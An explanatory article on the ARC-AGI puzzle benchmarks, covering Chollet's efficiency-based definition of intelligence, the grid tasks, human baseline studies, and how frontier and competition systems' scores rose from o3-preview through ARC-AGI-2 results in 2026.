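# Frontier model performance on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

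## The original ARC test and o3's score in December 2024

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. Its designer, François Chollet, published the first version in 2019 while working at Google. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The first two versions consist of static puzzles on coloured grids, and the third consists of small interactive games. People can solve the puzzles without special training. The leading AI models did badly on each version at release and later did very well, and researchers disagree about what the low and high scores prove. Much of that disagreement comes from the definition of intelligence behind the first test.

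### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) criticized AI researchers for measuring the wrong thing. They compared machines with people at particular tasks, such as chess or a video game, and treated a high score as progress toward intelligence. That inference is reasonable for people, because a strong chess player must have learned the game and could have used the same ability to learn other things. It can fail for a chess program, because developers can "buy" skill by writing knowledge of the game into the program or training it on as many games as they can generate. The score then depends on how much knowledge and data they put in, and is a poor guide to how the program would handle anything else.

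Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks new to both, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. In the formal version, measured intelligence rises with the difficulty of generalising from the practice material to the test, and falls with the amount of prior knowledge and experience the system needed. The measure is always relative to some range of tasks. Chollet also distinguishes a training algorithm, which could be considered intelligent, from the finished network it produces to play one game, which is only a "skill program".

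Chollet presented this definition as a useful one for building tests, not as the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that this is one manifestation of it. Psychologists make a related, older distinction between crystallized intelligence, which is stored knowledge and practised skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. He wanted to test fluid intelligence.

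ARC's design follows fairly directly from the definition. Because practice and prior knowledge can both raise a score, every task must be new to the system and to the people who built it, and should require only knowledge that everyone has. To identify that knowledge, Chollet used the theory of core knowledge from developmental psychology, which holds that humans have a few innate systems of assumptions. People expect objects to hold together, persist and affect each other by contact, and they expect some objects to be agents with goals. They can also count and compare small numbers, and they have a basic grasp of geometry, such as distance, or inside and outside. An ARC puzzle may draw on all of this, but not on words, arrows or pictures of familiar things such as cats.

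### A task and its rule

ARC-AGI-1 contains 1,000 puzzles. Chollet wrote most of them by hand, because a developer who reverse-engineered a puzzle-generating program could have solved every puzzle. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver then receives a new input grid and must produce the whole output grid, including its height and width. An answer counts only if every cell is correct. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, but later competitions allow two.

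Here is a small invented task, modelled on one of Chollet's illustrations, with 0 for the black background, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

```
Example 1                Example 2         Test
input      output        input   output    input         output
0 0 0 0 0  0 0 0 0 0     0 2 0   0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0   ?
2 0 0 0 1  0 0 0 2 1     0 0 0   0 0 0     1 0 0 0 2 2
0 0 0 0 0  0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0   0 2 0     0 0 0 0 0 0
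                         0 1 0   0 1 0
```

In both examples, the red cell travels in a straight line toward blue and stops when it touches. The first example alone would also fit a rule that red moves three places to the right, but in the second it moves two places down. On the test grid, blue lies to the left and the red object is two cells wide, so the whole bar slides left and the middle row of the answer is 1 2 2 0 0 0. Neither example contained a leftward move or an object bigger than one cell, so the solver has to use the core knowledge that adjacent cells of one colour form a single object, and that objects move whole and stop on contact. A language model usually gets the same puzzle as text, in lists of integers like those above.

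Chollet first divided the puzzles into 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. Anyone can download the 800 public puzzles, so they can end up in the training data of any model that learns from the web. Official competition scores therefore come from private tasks, run on machines without internet access. This excludes commercial models, which can be tested only by sending the puzzles to the companies that run them. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), the organisers created a "semi-private" set of 100 hidden tasks for commercial models and kept another 100 fully private. The companies have agreed not to retain the data, but ARC Prize concedes that some may leak over time. It monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a narrowing gap can be a sign of leakage. Scores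 on different sets are not interchangeable because, according to *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), the training puzzles are the easiest and the private ones the hardest, with the public evaluation puzzles in between.

The design motto in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* is "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", but the original puzzles are not easy for everyone. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, gave all 800 public puzzles to 1,729 crowd workers, with about ten to twelve people on each puzzle. With three attempts, the average success rate was 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles. With two attempts, it was 60.2% on the evaluation puzzles. Still, 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person. Older estimates of around 85% came from a sample of the training puzzles, which are easier. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026),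 in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, cite *H-ARC* for an average of 77% on the public evaluation puzzles, which is well above both of the study's figures for that set.

### From program search to test-time training

In 2019 Chollet judged that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, could make any progress on ARC. He thought a solver might instead use program synthesis. A developer would write a library of basic grid operations (rotate, crop, recolour, extend a line until it hits something), and the solver would chain them into candidate programs, run each one on the example pairs, and keep those that reproduced every output. It would then apply the best few to the test grid.

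A 2020 competition on the platform Kaggle drew 913 teams, and the winning entry solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search over hand-written operations. This approach stayed dominant for three years, despite its limits. A library of 100 operations yields 100 million different chains of four, so the search soon becomes unmanageable as rules get longer. It also cannot solve a puzzle that needs an operation missing from the library, however long it runs. And by Chollet's own standard, a good part of the credit for the score belongs to whoever wrote the library. According to Mitchell, the best systems had reached roughly 35% on the private set by early 2024.

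Language models meanwhile grew much larger, but their scores on this test barely rose. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 close to 0%, and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. All three are base models, which here means that they answer directly, without first working through a long chain of reasoning. Chollet's explanation is that such a model stores a vast number of small learned procedures and applies the one that best fits the prompt, but cannot assemble a new one if none fits. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, says that base models still did poorly on the first test as of March 2026.

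A result from 2024 makes this explanation more plausible and more specific. LeGris and colleagues describe a system that had GPT-4o write programs for each puzzle, about 8,000 code completions in all, and then took a vote among the programs. It solved 42% of the public evaluation puzzles. These are easier than the hidden ones, so the result is only loosely comparable with the 5%. Still, GPT-4o could evidently produce many parts of the solutions, and it did much better when a surrounding system tried out combinations and checked them.

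In June 2024 Chollet and Knoop launched the ARC Prize competition, with $600,000 for any open-source program that reached 85% on the private set within twelve hours on the competition's machines. About 1,430 teams entered. The breakthrough was test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using the examples from the puzzle it is about to answer. Competitors first trained a language model, typically with a few billion parameters or fewer, on large numbers of ARC-style puzzles. When a test puzzle arrived, the program made more example pairs by rotating, mirroring or recolouring the grids, so that three pairs in eight orientations became 24. It then trained the model briefly on these pairs before the model answered. The best open-source entry, from the ARChitects, scored 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% with an entry that was not open source.

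Mitchell was surprised that this worked so well and, she admits, a bit disappointed. ARC had attracted her because a solver should need hardly any training on the domain, only a handful of examples per puzzle, and modest computation. The winning methods needed extra training puzzles, extra examples and a great deal of computation. Chollet's own aims also support her complaint. He had wanted tasks for which nobody could easily generate more data, but rotating the grids was an easy way to do so.

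### The o3-preview result

The next jump came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) put it through the same testing as earlier models. Systems that generate a single chain of thought generally levelled off at around 30% on ARC-AGI-1. Then, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results for what later became known as o3-preview, at two levels of computation that OpenAI chose:

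| Task set | Compute | Samples per task | Score | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | Low | 6 | 75.7% | $2,680 | $26 |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | High | 1,024 | 87.5% | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | Low | 6 | 82.8% | $66,772 | $167 |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | High | 1,024 | 91.5% | $760,000 | $1,900 |

As Mitchell understands it, a sample is one independent run of the model on the puzzle, and the most common answer across the runs is used as the final answer. The costs are estimates, which ARC Prize revised in March 2025 and again in December 2025 to match the prices of comparable OpenAI models. One estimate looks like an error, because at the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize now uses, the 111 million tokens of the low-compute public run would cost about $8,900, not $66,772.

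Only the low setting's score of 75.7% counted for the public leaderboard, which had a spending limit of $10,000. The high setting used about 170 times as much computation and scored 12 points higher. With 100 tasks, the sampling error on either score is three or four points, so the gain is probably real. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task, so the low setting cost about five times as much as a person and the high setting about 900 times as much.

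In a study of crowd workers, the average participant solved 60.2% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in two attempts, and o3-preview scored well above that at both settings. But it failed about 9% of the puzzles even with 1,024 samples each, and ARC Prize describes the ones it failed as straightforward for humans. Nearly all of the 400 were solved by at least one participant in the study.

The objection to cost no longer held by February 2026. Vahdati and colleagues report that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had by then scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $1.88 a task, less than the $5 for a human, and that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored over 96% for $7.17 a task. They attribute much of the fall in cost since o3-preview to fewer parallel attempts per puzzle.

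A more lasting worry concerns training. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, which is 300 of the 400 puzzles. This broke no rule, since Chollet had always assumed that test-takers would have access to that set. He had also said that a solver should not need it. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the score came from it. (The foundation later came to suspect that ARC data had spread much more widely through the leading models.)

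OpenAI had published too little about o3 for outsiders to know how it worked. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought, with a second model judging which were promising, somewhat as the game-playing program AlphaZero searches through moves. On that reading, o3 was doing a form of program search, with programs written in plain English. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom Mitchell quotes, thought the talk of tree search was misguided and that o3 could be a single language model generating text in the ordinary way.

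The o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 was a different model, and it scored lower. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports 41% on the semi-private set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, counting seven missing answers at medium as wrong. At the high setting, the model returned only 37 of 100 answers. It got 82% of those right, but the model tends to return answers to easier puzzles first, so ARC Prize rightly declined to treat the figure as a score. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC, but the evidence does not show that this caused the drop from 75.7%, because OpenAI had also given the model less computation at test time, added image input and tuned it for chat and other products. Without direct ARC training, though probably with some indirect exposure, the model still scored well above the usual 30% ceiling.

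Writing for ARC Prize at the time, Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough. He said that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, that no amount of extra computation would have brought GPT-4 to the same level, and that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI. But he also wrote that passing ARC-AGI was not the same as achieving artificial general intelligence, and he did not think o3 had achieved it, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He believed o3 worked by generating programs in English, and he saw two further limits in that approach. The model could not run the programs and check the results, as a program-search system can, and it depended on reasoning examples that human experts had labelled.

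This was more modest than his hopes of 2019, when he conjectured that anyone could program a human-level ARC solver by showing it a few demonstrations, for a wide range of tasks that require fluid intelligence. He added that the conjecture might be entirely wrong, that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict anything outside the test, and that 1,000 partly overlapping puzzles might allow shortcuts. Mitchell raised a related doubt about o3, that a system can solve a puzzle without grasping the concept behind it, and suggested varying the puzzle to find out. With ARC-AGI-1 close to saturation, *PotARCin* (2026) still examines whether a model that gets a puzzle right has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases.

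By December 2024 the first test was nearing saturation even without o3. Chollet noted that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could already solve 81% of the private set. A harder successor in the same format was nearly ready. Based on early evidence, he expected o3 to score perhaps under 30% on it even at high compute, while a smart person with no training would still score above 95%. He also proposed that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines.

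## ARC-AGI-2 and the fall in scores in spring 2025

ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025, with different tasks in the same format as ARC-AGI-1. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that base models scored 0% and public reasoning models scored in the single digits, although at least two people had solved each task.

### Why the foundation replaced the first test

Chollet and his colleagues had started on a new version in late 2021, long before o3 came close to solving the old one. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) sets out their reasons, and the most damaging to the old version came from the 2020 competition. The winner solved only 20% of the private tasks, but a later analysis showed that the entries together had solved 49%, mostly with variants of brute-force search. So computing power could solve nearly half of the private test without much reasoning.

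The 100 private tasks also stayed the same through four competitions, during which entrants received about 10,000 scores. A single score reveals almost nothing, but thousands of them can show competitors which changes to a program help on those tasks. The test also had a low ceiling, since very capable people could solve over 97% of it without much effort. The foundation had little human data of its own for the hidden tasks beyond the results of two testers, who scored 97% and 98%.

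For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation removed from the evaluation sets every task that any entry had solved in 2020. The new tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more concepts. Their rules are also longer, so brute-force search takes far more computation. Reviewers looked for pairs of tasks that a single program could probably solve and removed the overlap.

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks, some of them from ARC-AGI-1, and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each (public, semi-private and private). The designers matched the three sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. Unlike on ARC-AGI-1, a score on one set should therefore predict the score on another, unless a developer has tuned the system to the public tasks.

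### The new tasks

While designing the test, the foundation studied where reasoning models failed and wrote new tasks to target those weaknesses. People later disagreed about whether this was a fair way to build a test. The foundation published three examples that at least two people had solved but no leading reasoning model had.

Task e3721c99, for example, requires symbolic interpretation. Part of the grid is a key made of coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes. The solver must colour each of the other shapes to match the rectangle with the same number of holes. The rectangles are symbols whose meaning holds only within this task. According to the foundation, models checked for symmetries and reflections, and even recognised connecting elements, but did not treat the symbols as having a meaning.

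Compositional reasoning means applying several rules that affect one another. In task cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on the one before. It is practically impossible to place the fifth object without placing the first four, so one early mistake ruins the answer. In task 898e7135, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects, and fits each one into the hole of the same shape. Models could reliably find and apply a single rule that covered the whole grid, but they struggled when several rules interacted.

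In task b5ca7ac4, the rule depends on context. The solver stacks the shapes at the side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline determines whether it goes to the left or the right. A model that discovers the stacking but misses this condition gets the answer wrong.

These failures are better established than their causes. One possible cause is that ARC-AGI-2 grids tend to be larger and more crowded than ARC-AGI-1 grids, so a model might infer a rule correctly and still get some cells wrong.

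### The human study

The foundation tested candidate tasks on 407 people in San Diego between November 2024 and May 2025. They worked alone at computers in a conference room, up to 34 at a time, in 90-minute sessions. Each person received $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for every task solved. Chollet and colleagues recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 62% of the attempts succeeded.

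An average of about seven people tried each test grid, but the number who tried each task is slightly unclear. The foundation's summary of the study, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), gives an average of nine or ten people for each of 1,417 tasks. This is consistent with dividing 13,405 attempts by 1,417 tasks, which gives 9.5. That calculation counts a person twice if they tried two test grids of the same task, and about a third of the tasks had more than one.

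A candidate task was kept only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. For tasks with several test grids, solving one of the grids was enough. This rule was looser than the definition in the official task documentation. ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)* says that a test-taker solves a task only by getting all of its test grids right. However, Chollet and colleagues also report that two independent testers completed each task in the three evaluation sets, so the case for solvability does not depend only on the looser rule.

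Participants spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each test grid they attempted, and 2.2 minutes on those they solved. The average time to complete a task was 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds. A year later, the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* put the time at about 300 seconds per ARC-AGI-2 task, against about 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the 2025 data, because even if people had spent every minute of all 515 sessions on puzzles, the average would be only about 210 seconds per attempt. The 300 seconds may include something else, such as the time people spent on failed attempts for each success. The 2025 figures are safer to use because they come directly from recorded attempts. On either figure, ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people several times as long as ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

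The participants came from a range of occupations, and their scores had no clear relationship with any background factor they reported, including experience with programming, mathematics and puzzles. The foundation takes this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving rather than a specialised skill. That is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak because the participants were volunteers describing their own abilities.

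### Why 100% and 60% can both be right

The launch announcement gives two human scores for ARC-AGI-2: 100% for a panel in which at least two people solved each task, and 60% for the average participant. A small invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose ten people try each of five tasks:

| Task | People who tried it | People who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 6 |
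| D | 10 | 4 |
| E | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 50 attempts | 30 solutions |

Every task has at least two solvers, so the set counts as 100% solvable, even though only 30 of the 50 attempts succeeded, for an average score of 60%. It is possible that nobody solved all five tasks. With ten people attempting each task, the set would still count as 100% solvable if only two of them solved each one, for an average score of 20%.

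A model takes the test alone, so the 60% is the better human score to compare it with. The launch table obscures this by listing the panel's 100% next to a 98% for ARC-AGI-1, so a reader could easily conclude that the second test was slightly easier for people than the first. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the 98% was the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks.

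The table also lists the 60% average beside 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1 and labels all its scores as two-attempt results. But the 64.2% is the three-attempt average from LeGris and colleagues, whose two-attempt average of 60.2% is almost identical to the new one. This gives some support to the foundation's claim that the new test was about as easy for people as the old one, at least by success rate. The comparison is rough because the ARC-AGI-1 participants did a few puzzles online for small payments, while the ARC-AGI-2 participants spent 90 minutes in a supervised room.

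The task documentation gives another average for ARC-AGI-2, 66% for the public evaluation set. The LessWrong post calculates 53% or lower for the semi-private set by dividing an average of 4.8 solvers, read off a chart, by nine or ten participants. But the chart counts solvers of individual test grids, and only about seven people tried each grid. Dividing by seven instead gives a figure in the high sixties, close to the official 66%. Chollet and colleagues also report that, on average, 75% of the people who attempted a test grid in the final collection solved it, but that collection includes the easier training tasks.

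The conditions of the study probably lowered these averages. According to the post, people with 90 minutes and $5 for each solution do best by moving on quickly from hard puzzles. The study also counted any task viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a task after that point counted as a failure. With more time and a reason to persist, the same people might have done considerably better.

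The two-solver rule can also let a very hard task through by luck. If only one person in nine could solve a task, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least two of nine participants would solve it. According to the post, over 300 candidate tasks were rejected for having fewer than two solvers, so the designers evidently produced many puzzles near or beyond that limit, and some probably got through. A few tasks are also ambiguous by design and need two guesses. The foundation's motto, "Easy for Humans", therefore overstates how easy parts of this test are. The study shows that ordinary people can solve the tasks, but not that any particular person can solve nearly all of them.

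### The first model scores

The table below gives results ARC Prize published between March and June 2025. The two June rows come from ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, and the cost is per ARC-AGI-2 task.

| Model | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Base | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 | March |
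| Grok 3 | Base | 5.5% | 0.0% | $0.14 | June |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Base | 4.4% | 0.0% | $0.012 | June |
| o3-mini (high) | Reasoning | 35% | 0.0% | $0.41 | March |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 | March |
| o1-pro (low) | Reasoning | 23.3% | 0.9% | not given | May |
| o3 (low) | Reasoning | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 | April |
| o4-mini (medium) | Reasoning | 41.8% | 2.4% | $0.23 | May (cost from April) |
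| o3 (medium) | Reasoning | 53.0% | 3.0% | $2.52 | May (cost from April) |

The fall from one test to the other is far too large to be chance. The ARChitects' program from the 2024 competition also fell, from 53.5% to about 3%. The 2020 winner dropped from 17% to 1.6%, partly because the foundation had removed every task that the 2020 entries could solve.

The differences within the ARC-AGI-2 column mean very little. A score of 3.0% on 120 tasks is three or four correct answers, with a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. For example, o3-mini (high) scored 0.0% in the March table and 3.0% in the May table, level with o3 (medium). Base models generally scored zero, but eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.3%, which is one or two tasks, at a cost of less than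 half a cent per task.

One of the designers' goals for ARC-AGI-2 was a wider range of useful scores, so that the test could separate stronger systems from weaker ones. In spring 2025 it did little to separate them, because nearly every system scored at the bottom of the scale. When ARC Prize tested o3 and o4-mini in April, it acknowledged that ARC-AGI-1 was still the more sensitive test and recommended ARC-AGI-2 for measuring future models.

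The table leaves out o3-preview, which set the December 2024 record. The launch announcement listed it at 4%, with an asterisk. ARC Prize had estimated that figure from ARC-AGI-1 tasks carried over into the new test, and had not run the model on the full semi-private set. It guessed by the same method that the high-compute setting might reach 15 to 20%, at thousands of dollars per task. The 3.0% for o3 (medium) is a measured score, but OpenAI released a different model in April from the one it had previewed, so that score neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

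The released models returned too few answers at their high reasoning settings for a fair score, as on ARC-AGI-1. In April, o3 returned 15 of 120 answers and got about one right. o4-mini returned 11 and got two right.

The announcement puts the cost of the human panel at $17 per task, including attendance fees, although ARC Prize believed people could do the work for $2 to $5 per task. o3 (medium) cost $2.52 per task, which is within that range, but it solved so few tasks that each correct answer cost about $84.

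### The claim that scale was not enough

In its launch announcement, the foundation concluded from these results that tasks easy for people and hard for AI reveal gaps in ability that do not close spontaneously through "scaling up", and that progress would need new ideas. The benchmark's web page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, is more specific: "Log-linear scaling is insufficient to beat ARC-AGI-2."

Log-linear scaling means that each time a developer multiplies the computation by a given factor, the score rises by the same number of points. The foundation's estimates for o3-preview show why reaching 85%, the target for the competition's grand prize, by adding computation looked hopeless. If the high setting's roughly 170-fold increase in computation took the model from 4% to between 15 and 20% on ARC-AGI-2, each 170-fold increase would add 11 to 16 points. Getting from 4% to 85% would then take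 between five and seven such increases, and the first already brought the cost to thousands of dollars per task.

This is a good argument against running the same model for longer, but a much weaker one against the next generation of models, because better training can raise the whole curve. The web page allows for that by saying that beating the test would take "new test-time adaptation algorithms or novel AI systems". But almost any improvement in how a company trains a reasoning model could count as a new algorithm, so it is hard to say what result would have proved the claim wrong.

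In its June comparison, ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-2 "completely unsolved" and argued that such uniformly poor results strongly suggested limitations common to all the leading reasoning models. The same page lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 8.6%, above the foundation's own 5% threshold for a meaningful signal. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, called the result clear evidence that the best models were far below human-level general intelligence, but added that a high score would not prove a model had reached that level.

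The low scores showed that these models could not yet do the tasks, but they were a poor guide to how close the models were to succeeding. If a task takes ten dependent steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it will complete the task only about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete 60% of such tasks, as many as the average person in the San Diego study. Real tasks are less regular, but because a nearly correct grid earns no credit, a modest gain in reliability could produce a very large jump in the score. Later models scored above 90%.

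## How ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from 3% to over 90%

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. By the end of that year, the best verified scores were around 54%, and in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. The table below lists the leading systems and a few cheaper, lower-scoring ones. Commercial models are tested on the semi-private tasks, while the yearly competition ranks its entries on the private ones.

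| Date | System | Score | Task set | Cost per task | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | Semi-private | $2.52 | ARC Prize |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | Semi-private | — | ARC Prize |
| November 2025 | NVARC | 24.03% | Private | $0.20 | Kaggle competition |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | Semi-private | $0.81 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private | $2.20 | ARC Prize |
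| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (X-High) | 52.9% | Semi-private | $1.90 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% | Semi-private | $31 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | Semi-private | — | ARC Prize |
| Early 2026 | Johan Land's refinement system | 72.9% | Semi-private | — | ARC Prize |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Semi-private | $13.62 | ARC Prize |
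| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | Semi-private | — | ARC Prize |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | Semi-private | — | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | Semi-private | — | ARC Prize |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Semi-private | — | ARC Prize |

A dash marks a missing cost. Most of the late-2025 figures come from ARC Prize's review of that year's competition (ARC Prize, 2025). The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think come from Vahdati and colleagues. The scores from June 2026 onward come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which gives no costs.

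By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think and Claude Opus 4.6 (68.8%) had both passed the 60% average of the people tested in San Diego. Differences at the top of the table now mean little; for example, GPT-6.2's lead over GPT-6 amounts to one of the 120 tasks.

The website IntuitionLabs reports two higher scores from early 2026, 95.1% for Imbue's Darwinian Evolver and 97.9% for a system from Confluence Lab. They are not in the table because it is unclear whether the systems were tested on the hidden tasks, and a developer can tune a system to the public ones.

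### Synthetic puzzles and test-time training

Two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, built NVARC, which won the 2025 competition. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on computer-generated puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues say the winning score relied on hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. Sorokin and Puget also used test-time training, as the ARChitects had in 2024. NVARC then combined the model's answers with those of a much smaller network of the kind described below.

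The ARChitects' 2024 program had scored only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so test-time training was not enough by itself. NVARC's additions brought the score to 24.03%. The synthetic puzzles probably account for much of the gain, but the team changed several things at once, so the final score doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new masked-diffusion model. It starts with hidden cells, fills them in, and can revise its own answer, whereas an ordinary language model writes out a grid one cell after another. MindsAI came third with 12.64%, using a heavily engineered form of test-time training.

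NVIDIA announced that its small model had outperformed far larger and more expensive ones. It had beaten the models from the spring, but by the time ARC Prize published the competition results in December, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored higher, at about four and eleven times the cost per task, respectively.

### Very small networks

The 2025 competition also gave prizes for papers. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won first place with the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of 7 million parameters, which makes it several hundred times smaller than NVARC's language model. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe how it works. The network keeps the puzzle (x), its current answer (y), and a set of numbers that serve as working notes (z). It then runs this procedure:

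```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat n times:
        z = network(x, y, z)     revise the notes
    y = network(y, z)            revise the answer
```

The Tiny Recursive Model runs the same small network many times, which lets it do a long computation with few parameters. Each round starts with a complete answer, so the network can correct earlier mistakes. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-2 score is about the same as that of Claude Opus 4 in June 2025, though Claude Opus 4 is a general-purpose model and this network can only solve grid puzzles.

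CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. These start at random values for each puzzle, and the network trains on that puzzle alone. It runs for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, searching for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. A description that states the rule once is shorter than one that lists every output cell, so searching for a short description favors finding the rule. CompressARC scored at least 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 score is below the 5% that the foundation treats as noise, but the ARC-AGI-1 score is solid evidence that a program can solve some ARC puzzles with no previous exposure to ARC.

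Small networks have improved since then but still score far below the commercial models. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a 75-million-parameter network, trained from scratch on ARC data, solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. A combination of eight such networks solved about 22%.

### Refinement loops and code execution

A refinement loop uses a model in a procedure that proposes an answer, checks it and revises it. Checking is possible because the puzzle's example pairs include the correct outputs.

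For example, in the invented puzzle from the first section, where a red cell slides toward a blue one, a model might first generate the rule that red moves three places to the right. The loop applies this rule to both examples and gets the correct grid for the first but a wrong one for the second, where red should have moved two places down. It returns the mismatch to the model, which might then generate the rule that red slides toward blue until the two touch. This rule reproduces both examples, so the loop applies it to the test grid. A real system generates many candidate rules in parallel and builds new ones from the best.

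Jeremy Berman's system writes the candidate rules as English instructions, which a model must then carry out. Eric Pang's writes them as Python programs and saves useful pieces in a library for later puzzles. Code has the advantage that the computer executes every step exactly, so any mismatch must come from the rule itself. Pang's system runs and checks its own programs, and in December 2024 Chollet had listed the inability to do this as one of o3's main limits.

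Another system, SOAR, also trains on its own search attempts, using them to fine-tune its language model so that the model makes better proposals next time. According to ARC Prize, SOAR reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

The clearest measurement of what a loop adds comes from the company Poetiq, which built one around Gemini 3 Pro. The model scored 31% alone and 54% with the loop, but the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task.

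A loop can miss errors because a rule may fit all the examples and still fail on the test grid, just as "three places to the right" fitted the first example. The loop also needs a model that proposes a roughly correct rule reasonably often. Chollet and colleagues found that adding external loops meaningfully improved the commercial models of late 2025 if the model already had enough knowledge of the domain. They expected AI companies to build such loops into their products soon.

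### Longer reasoning and better models

A reasoning model can do something similar within its chain of thought. In one passage published by ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution breaks one of the puzzle's constraints and looks for another arrangement. Longer chains leave more room for this, though the model may not need the extra room. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

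The results for a single model at different settings show roughly how much extra reasoning can raise scores. In ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 46.0% at low effort, 56.0% at high effort and 61.4% at maximum effort. Chance also plays a part, since the model failed at least three public tasks at maximum effort that it solved at high effort.

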